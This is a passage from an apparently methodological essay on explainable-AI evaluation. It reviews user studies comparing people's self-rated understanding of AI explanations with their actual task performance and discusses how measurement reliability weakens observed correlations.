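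Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) saw a similar fall with 271 participants in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* A system recommended restaurants to a group of friends, and participants rated how well they understood the system and could predict its behaviour. They rated themselves lower after answering six questions about that behaviour.

A ranking task could also lower users' ratings of their own understanding. Someone who hesitates over whether to rank debt or income higher learns that she is unsure, and may then give a lower rating than she would have before the task. Studies that give the questionnaire before the task therefore aren't directly comparable with studies that give it after.

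### Ratings collected alongside rankings

The most direct evidence would be a study that scored users' rankings against attributions and correlated the scores with the same users' questionnaire ratings. A limited search found no such study, though one may well exist. The clinicians who reranked patients' risk factors also said which explanation had influenced them most, but the researchers did not compare the clinicians' rankings with the model's.

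*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used a task close to ranking. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), participants picked the two sources of reward, such as dots or ghosts in a video game, that mattered most to an AI player. The correct answer came from the player's known reward weights instead of attributions. Towers and colleagues report that in this experiment, their own, and a third, self-reports had little or no relation to accuracy.

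Two recent studies asked participants about the order of the inputs but published only the ratings. The first, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested FeatureSHAP, which divides a prompt or a program into meaningful parts and gives each part an attribution. The 37 participants, about half of them PhD students, saw six examples with the parts shaded by importance. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the most strongly shaded parts mattered most to the model's output, and whether the shading helped them. Those who answered the first question with less than 4 could propose a different order.

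Those proposed orders are a kind of participant ranking, but the paper doesn't report how they compared with the attributions. Comparing them would not be a normal ranking test, because only participants who disagreed with what they saw proposed an order.

Most median ratings were 4 out of 5, and Vitale and colleagues conclude from this that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. But participants only said whether the shading would help them accept, change or reject the output. They didn't have to find a fault in it, and no group worked without the shading. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the shaded requirements well and ignored the others. The ratings show that people found the shading reasonable and expected it to help, which is a good reason to run an experiment on whether it improves their decisions.

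The second study, *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), showed 50 people recommendations from an AI system and its sources, ranked by influence. For investment advice, the sources included company accounts and financial news. Participants said which source they thought had influenced the recommendation most, but they could see the ranking, and the paper doesn't report how many were right. After three scenarios, they answered a single thumbs-up-or-down question about whether the ranked evidence had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Of the 50, 46 gave a thumbs up.

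A person who understood the recommendation better and therefore trusted it less would have had no good way to answer. The evaluation also didn't compare the ranked list of sources with an unranked one. In the investment scenario, the four influence scores were 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, so users could feel that they had learned an order even though the sources were nearly tied. Anbalagan and colleagues call their evaluation formative and propose a controlled study next, so the 92% is best treated as a preliminary result.

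### Ratings and performance on other tasks

More researchers have compared ratings with performance on tasks other than ranking inputs. Their results show how far people's opinions of an explanation can differ from what they can do with it, but not how tau relates to ratings.

Shymanski and colleagues had 189 Americans choose the best ages for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Participants saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also got an explanation with a usable reason, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group got a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information, such as that the best age produces the most benefits. A third group got no explanation. Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

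The average test error was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between real and placebic explanations was statistically significant. Yet those two groups differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations.

Across participants, the relation between ratings and errors depended heavily on the question:

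| What participants rated | One of the three statements | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | "The practice section prepared me well for the test section." | −0.39 |
| Explanatory power | "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent." | −0.07 (not significant) |

The negative signs mean that people with smaller errors gave higher ratings. Unsurprisingly, enjoying the agent had little to do with accuracy. The other two correlations are harder to interpret, because participants had seen their errors and bonus payments before filling in the questionnaire. Someone who has just done badly on a test has an obvious reason to say that the practice didn't prepare her. The −0.39 correlation may show that people can read their own results, and we can't use it to judge how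 well they would have assessed their understanding without seeing those results.

In an experiment by Towers and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify the goal of an AI that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had trained four versions of the AI, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw four kinds of explanation, answered four questions using each kind, and rated each kind from 1 to 5. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

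| Explanation | Correct goals | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Map of important image areas | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants were most accurate with the explanation they rated best, but they gave the worst ratings to the reward forecast, which had the second-highest accuracy. Those low ratings may have been partly deserved. Participants did well with the forecast mainly on the goal of losing a life, the only goal with negative rewards, where their accuracy was 50.5%. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%, so most of the time they were right to find it difficult. The map of important areas is the explanation most similar to those in a ranking test.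 Participants did slightly worse than chance with it, although they rated their understanding above the middle of the scale.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the descriptions of the next action, it fell from 29% to 21% over the same range. Too few people chose "very unconfident" to conclude much from those answers. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only when the explanation worked. Baer and colleagues similarly found that ratings tracked accuracy only when explanations were fully correct.

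In the restaurant study, some participants saw only the friends' ratings and the recommendation, some also got a sentence of explanation, and some got the sentence and a chart. These groups didn't differ significantly in their test scores or in their self-rated understanding. Both measures did depend on the rule that the system used to combine the friends' ratings. Participants scored lowest, and rated their understanding lowest, for a rule that counted how many friends had rated a restaurant above 3, but the other rule it differed from significantly was not the same for the two measures. Waterschoot and colleagues don't report how the two measures correlated across individuals.

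People sometimes prefer the explanation that helps them less. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, explained a simulated self-driving car to 231 people. Each person got the car's rules as a decision tree, a computer program, or one of two plain-text versions, then predicted what the car would do next in four videos. People with the tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more answers right than people with either text, but participants rated one of the texts as significantly more useful than the tree. They rated the tree and the texts about equally easy to use, so the preference for language over trees was narrower than the paper's summary suggests.

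Experience with computer science improved people's performance with trees and programs relative to text, and it also raised their ratings of programs relative to text. So the ratings reflected a real difference between users, even though they favoured the wrong explanation on average.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports the most positive result. Its 286 participants answered questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent, which was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then filled in a 30-item questionnaire with statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning." People who gave higher ratings also tended to answer more questions correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.15.

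Silva and colleagues say their questionnaire "strongly correlates" with performance, among other things, but the correlation with performance was only 0.15, which is weak. The p-value of 0.01 only means that the correlation is probably above zero. The questionnaire correlated much more strongly with another questionnaire, about trust (0.56). Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so their ratings may partly reflect their knowledge of how well they were doing. People who saw no explanations gave an average total of 158 on a scale from 30 to 210, compared with 145 for people who saw the agent's probability for each answer.

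### Why a weak correlation is hard to interpret

A low correlation between ratings and scores can mean that the two measure different things. It can also mean that one of them is noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $R_\tau$ is the reliability of users' ranking scores and $R_q$ that of their questionnaire ratings, and the errors in the two are unrelated, then

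$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_\tau R_q}$$

Take a study in which each person ranks the inputs for one applicant. In the earlier example of pooled answers, two taus from the same user had a correlation of 0.3, which makes the reliability of a single tau 0.3. Questionnaires with several items do better. The three subscales that Silva and colleagues derived from their questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.83, so 0.8 is a fair assumption. If the true correlation is 0.6, the researcher can expect to observe

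$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.29$$

Even if ratings and rankings measured exactly the same thing, the observed correlation would be only 0.49. More rankings per person help, because averaging $k$ of them raises the reliability to $kR_\tau/(1+(k-1)R_\tau)$:

| Rankings per person | Reliability of average tau | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
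| 5 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

With 30 participants and one ranking each, the observed correlation would usually fall between −0.07 and 0.59. A researcher would need about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from zero. A small study that reports "no correlation" may therefore have missed a fairly strong one.

Noise may also have weakened the published correlations. Silva and colleagues don't report the reliability of their accuracy scores. If it was also 0.3, their correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.31, which is still modest. In the Social Security study, noise can't easily explain the difference between the correlations of −0.39 and −0.07, because the test errors came from the same task and each rating averaged three statements. The content of the statements is a better explanation.

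Correlations can also be low because the task is too easy. When a sorted bar chart stays on the screen, nearly everyone gets a tau of 1, so the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with ratings. Correlations can be too high if people are told their results before they rate the explanation, because both measures then share a cause, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

### Better users and better explanations

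Even if researchers find a high correlation, they still may not know which explanation to choose. For example, three people see the bar chart of the loan attributions and three others get the lender's letter. All six rank the inputs and rate their explanation from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Taus of the three users | Their ratings | Average tau | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
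| Letter | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.4 | 6 |

Among people who saw the same explanation, the correlation between ratings and taus is 1. But the letter has the higher average rating and the chart has the higher average tau, so a company that chose by ratings would send the letter. Across all six people, the correlation is −0.2, which doesn't show how ratings relate to taus among people who saw the same explanation or how the two explanations compare.

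Users can know how they did compared with others who saw the same explanation, but their ratings may not show which explanation is better, because they never saw the one the other group got. Conversely, average ratings might identify the better explanation without showing which of its users understood it.

The published studies make different comparisons. The 0.15 correlation from Silva and colleagues is across users. Their average questionnaire totals also differed between explanations, from 145 for probabilities to 177 for counterfactuals, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. Tambwekar and Gombolay compared explanations and found that the ratings and the predictions disagreed.

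Towers and colleagues' table also allows a rough comparison of explanations. Ordering the four explanations by accuracy and by any one of the three ratings gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33, but a random order would agree at least that well 38% of the time. Researchers would need results for many more explanations, not just more users, to learn whether better explanations generally get higher ratings.

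### When ratings are worth having

Towers and colleagues argue that self-reports can't establish whether an explanation is effective, and Buçinca and colleagues had already warned in 2020 against relying on them. The evidence supports that view when it comes to choosing between explanations. The clearest evidence comes from placebic explanations, because people liked the agent just as much when its explanations contained no new information. A developer who adjusted explanations to raise satisfaction would therefore have no reason to make them informative.

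Ratings are still worth collecting even if they can't substitute for measures of performance, because people outside a study don't have to look at an explanation. A loan officer who finds one useless may ignore it, however much it could have taught them. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants called the program "functionally useless", although people with the program improved their predictions more than people with one of the texts did.

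Users are also the best judges of their own goals. The applicant with a tau of 1 wants to know how to get the loan, so she isn't mistaken when she says the chart isn't useful to her. Her answer is evidence against premise 4, which the ranking task doesn't test. She is a much worse judge of whether she has understood the model, since she can't see the model to check.

Under some conditions, ratings can also give some indication of understanding. The question should be about a specific ability, because general enjoyment was almost unrelated to performance. Participants should answer after attempting the task, when they have had a chance to notice what they don't know, but before seeing their results. Researchers should also have independent evidence that the explanation is correct. Shymanski and colleagues mention evidence that experts' ratings are more informative, but expertise doesn't guarantee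 that a rating reflects understanding. In the study of ranked sources, all 25 professionals gave a thumbs up, and nobody checked what they had understood.

A ranking study can meet these conditions by asking one extra question: "How many of the ten pairs do you think you put in the right order?" The answer is on the same scale as the score. Someone who says nine expects a tau of 0.8. If she got only seven right, her tau is 0.4 and she overestimated by two pairs. If people with the bar chart expect nine and get nine, while people with the letter expect nine and get six, the letter has made them overconfident. Neither a satisfaction scale nor tau alone would show this.
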